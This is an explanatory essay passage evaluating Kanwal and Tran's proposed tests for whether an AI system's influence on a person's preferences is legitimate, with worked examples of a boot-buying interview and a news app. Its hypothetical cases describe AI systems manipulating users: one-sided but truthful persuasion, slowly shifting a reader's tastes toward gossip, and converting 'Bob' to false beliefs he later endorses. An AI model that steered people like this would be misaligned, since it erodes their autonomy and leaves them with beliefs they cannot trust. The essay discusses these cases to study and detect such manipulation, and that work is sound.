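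But an assistant could also reduce this conflict by persuading her to stop caring about animals. Kanwal and Tran would rather people change an instrumental goal than a deeper commitment, but a measure of disagreement does not show which layer changed. To find out, the interviewer would have to compare each ranking with the same ranking from before the interview.

Epistemic integrity requires that the expected error in any belief that influences the buyer's preferences doesn't increase. One suggested measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the truth. If a leather-free pair is waterproof, and she raises her probability of this from 0.5 to 0.9, her error falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

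An assistant can meet this requirement and still be one-sided. If it tells her only true things about wet ground, all her answers about waterproofing may improve. Researchers should also ask her about facts the assistant left out and how often she expects to walk through water. If talking about bogs has made her overestimate that, her error has increased even though everything the assistant said was true.

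Bounded influence limits how far the AI may move her preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here d is a distance, and E_π and E_π₀ are averages under the AI's policy and the baseline. Δ(t) must stay below a limit at every step, and its sum must stay within a budget. The baseline might be minimal intervention, or a human tutor if the purpose is education.

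Researchers could get a baseline for the boot buyers from a randomly selected group who choose without an interview. To measure the change at each step, they could stop some interviews after the first question, others after the second, and so on, and have those people choose boots immediately. Each person would then choose only once.

The formula compares averages, so opposite changes cancel out, as they could in the GATE study's check. A budget also counts all influence the same way, even though an honest explanation of soles may change what a first-time buyer wants more than a subtle sales pitch would.

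Empowerment means the AI should keep a person's options open, especially while it is uncertain what she wants. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this. Other researchers often define empowerment by how strongly someone's actions affect what happens next, but Kanwal and Tran add that she must also remain able to revise her beliefs and preferences. Researchers could test this after the interview by changing the holiday from a bog to a desert and seeing whether the buyer can work out which boots she now needs. If she just repeats "waterproof", the interview has probably left her with a conclusion she can't adapt.

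### When the system may have produced the endorsement

Kanwal and Tran's remaining requirement is reflective endorsement. They write τ for the whole trajectory and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end, and require that

D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

D_refl is high if the buyer, looking back, would prefer an available alternative to what happened. In a study, researchers could show her a different interview that covers hot feet instead of wet ground, and ask whether she would rather have had that one.

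The difficulty is that final reward also uses θ_T as its standard. After ten days of gossip, the news reader may sincerely approve of what the app did, and so may Bob after his conversion. Their approval shows that the influence worked, but it is little evidence of whether the influence was legitimate.

The other requirements would rule out some of these cases. Bob now holds false beliefs, so he would fail the test of epistemic integrity. The reader is a harder case because she can enjoy gossip without believing anything false. If her taste changed slowly enough to stay within the budget, she might pass all five tests. Kanwal and Tran mention that a developer could check endorsement over a longer period. This would help if her enthusiasm faded, but not if the app kept renewing it.

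Philosophers have disagreed about a similar standard for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Carroll and colleagues report that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggests that people should approve of the nudge both before and after. ParetoUD generalises his condition, and both can rule out influence that a person would approve of only afterwards. The reader who finds history essays dull may refuse them today, although she would be grateful for them later.

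Better information would not always settle the matter. If the buyer rejected a pair only because she thought it was leather, correcting her belief is enough, and her earlier and later selves could both accept the correction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish such cases from "genuine value change", in which a person's informed preferences change. Information would not settle the reader's case, because no fact about history would show her that she ought to enjoy essays on it.

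A more demanding test is whether the endorsement survives further thought. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses the ideal of "reflective equilibrium", in which no further reflection would change a person's judgement. Researchers could approximate it by giving the reader the best case against her new taste and asking her again a month later. This would expose some shallow approval. But Bob might be able to answer every objection and still not have reached his view freely.

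It may be easier to ask people how they are willing to be influenced. *Recognising the importance of preference change* calls these "preference-change preferences". Before the interview, the boot buyer might agree to explanations and photographs but not to attempts to frighten her. Afterwards, she or an independent reader could check the transcript against what she had agreed to. Her earlier preferences would then limit the method without ruling out a change in what she wants, so the news reader could agree to try unfamiliar essays before she likes them. People's answers would still not be a neutral starting point, because earlier influences shaped their views about persuasion too, and the system's wording could affect what they agree to.

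Checking transcripts requires rules about what to look for, and some could be adapted from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models. Under its rules, an AI does not distort someone's values if it helps her express values she already held, or if she changes her position because it corrected a factual misunderstanding. The main difficulty is that a transcript often won't show which values she already held unless someone asked her at the start.

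Kanwal and Tran's paper contains no experiment, and nobody seems to have tested their proposal separately. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the paper but instead examines how alignment interacts with social change across a whole population. The proposal does not specify the tolerances, baseline or exact measures, so a developer could make almost any system pass by choosing generous limits.

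Researchers could first test the five measures on the three interviewers proposed for the boot experiment, because they would already know which two are slanted and how. They would give the results to analysts who don't know which interviewer produced them. If the analysts can't identify the two slanted interviewers using the measures, the measures are unlikely to reveal a bias that nobody planned.
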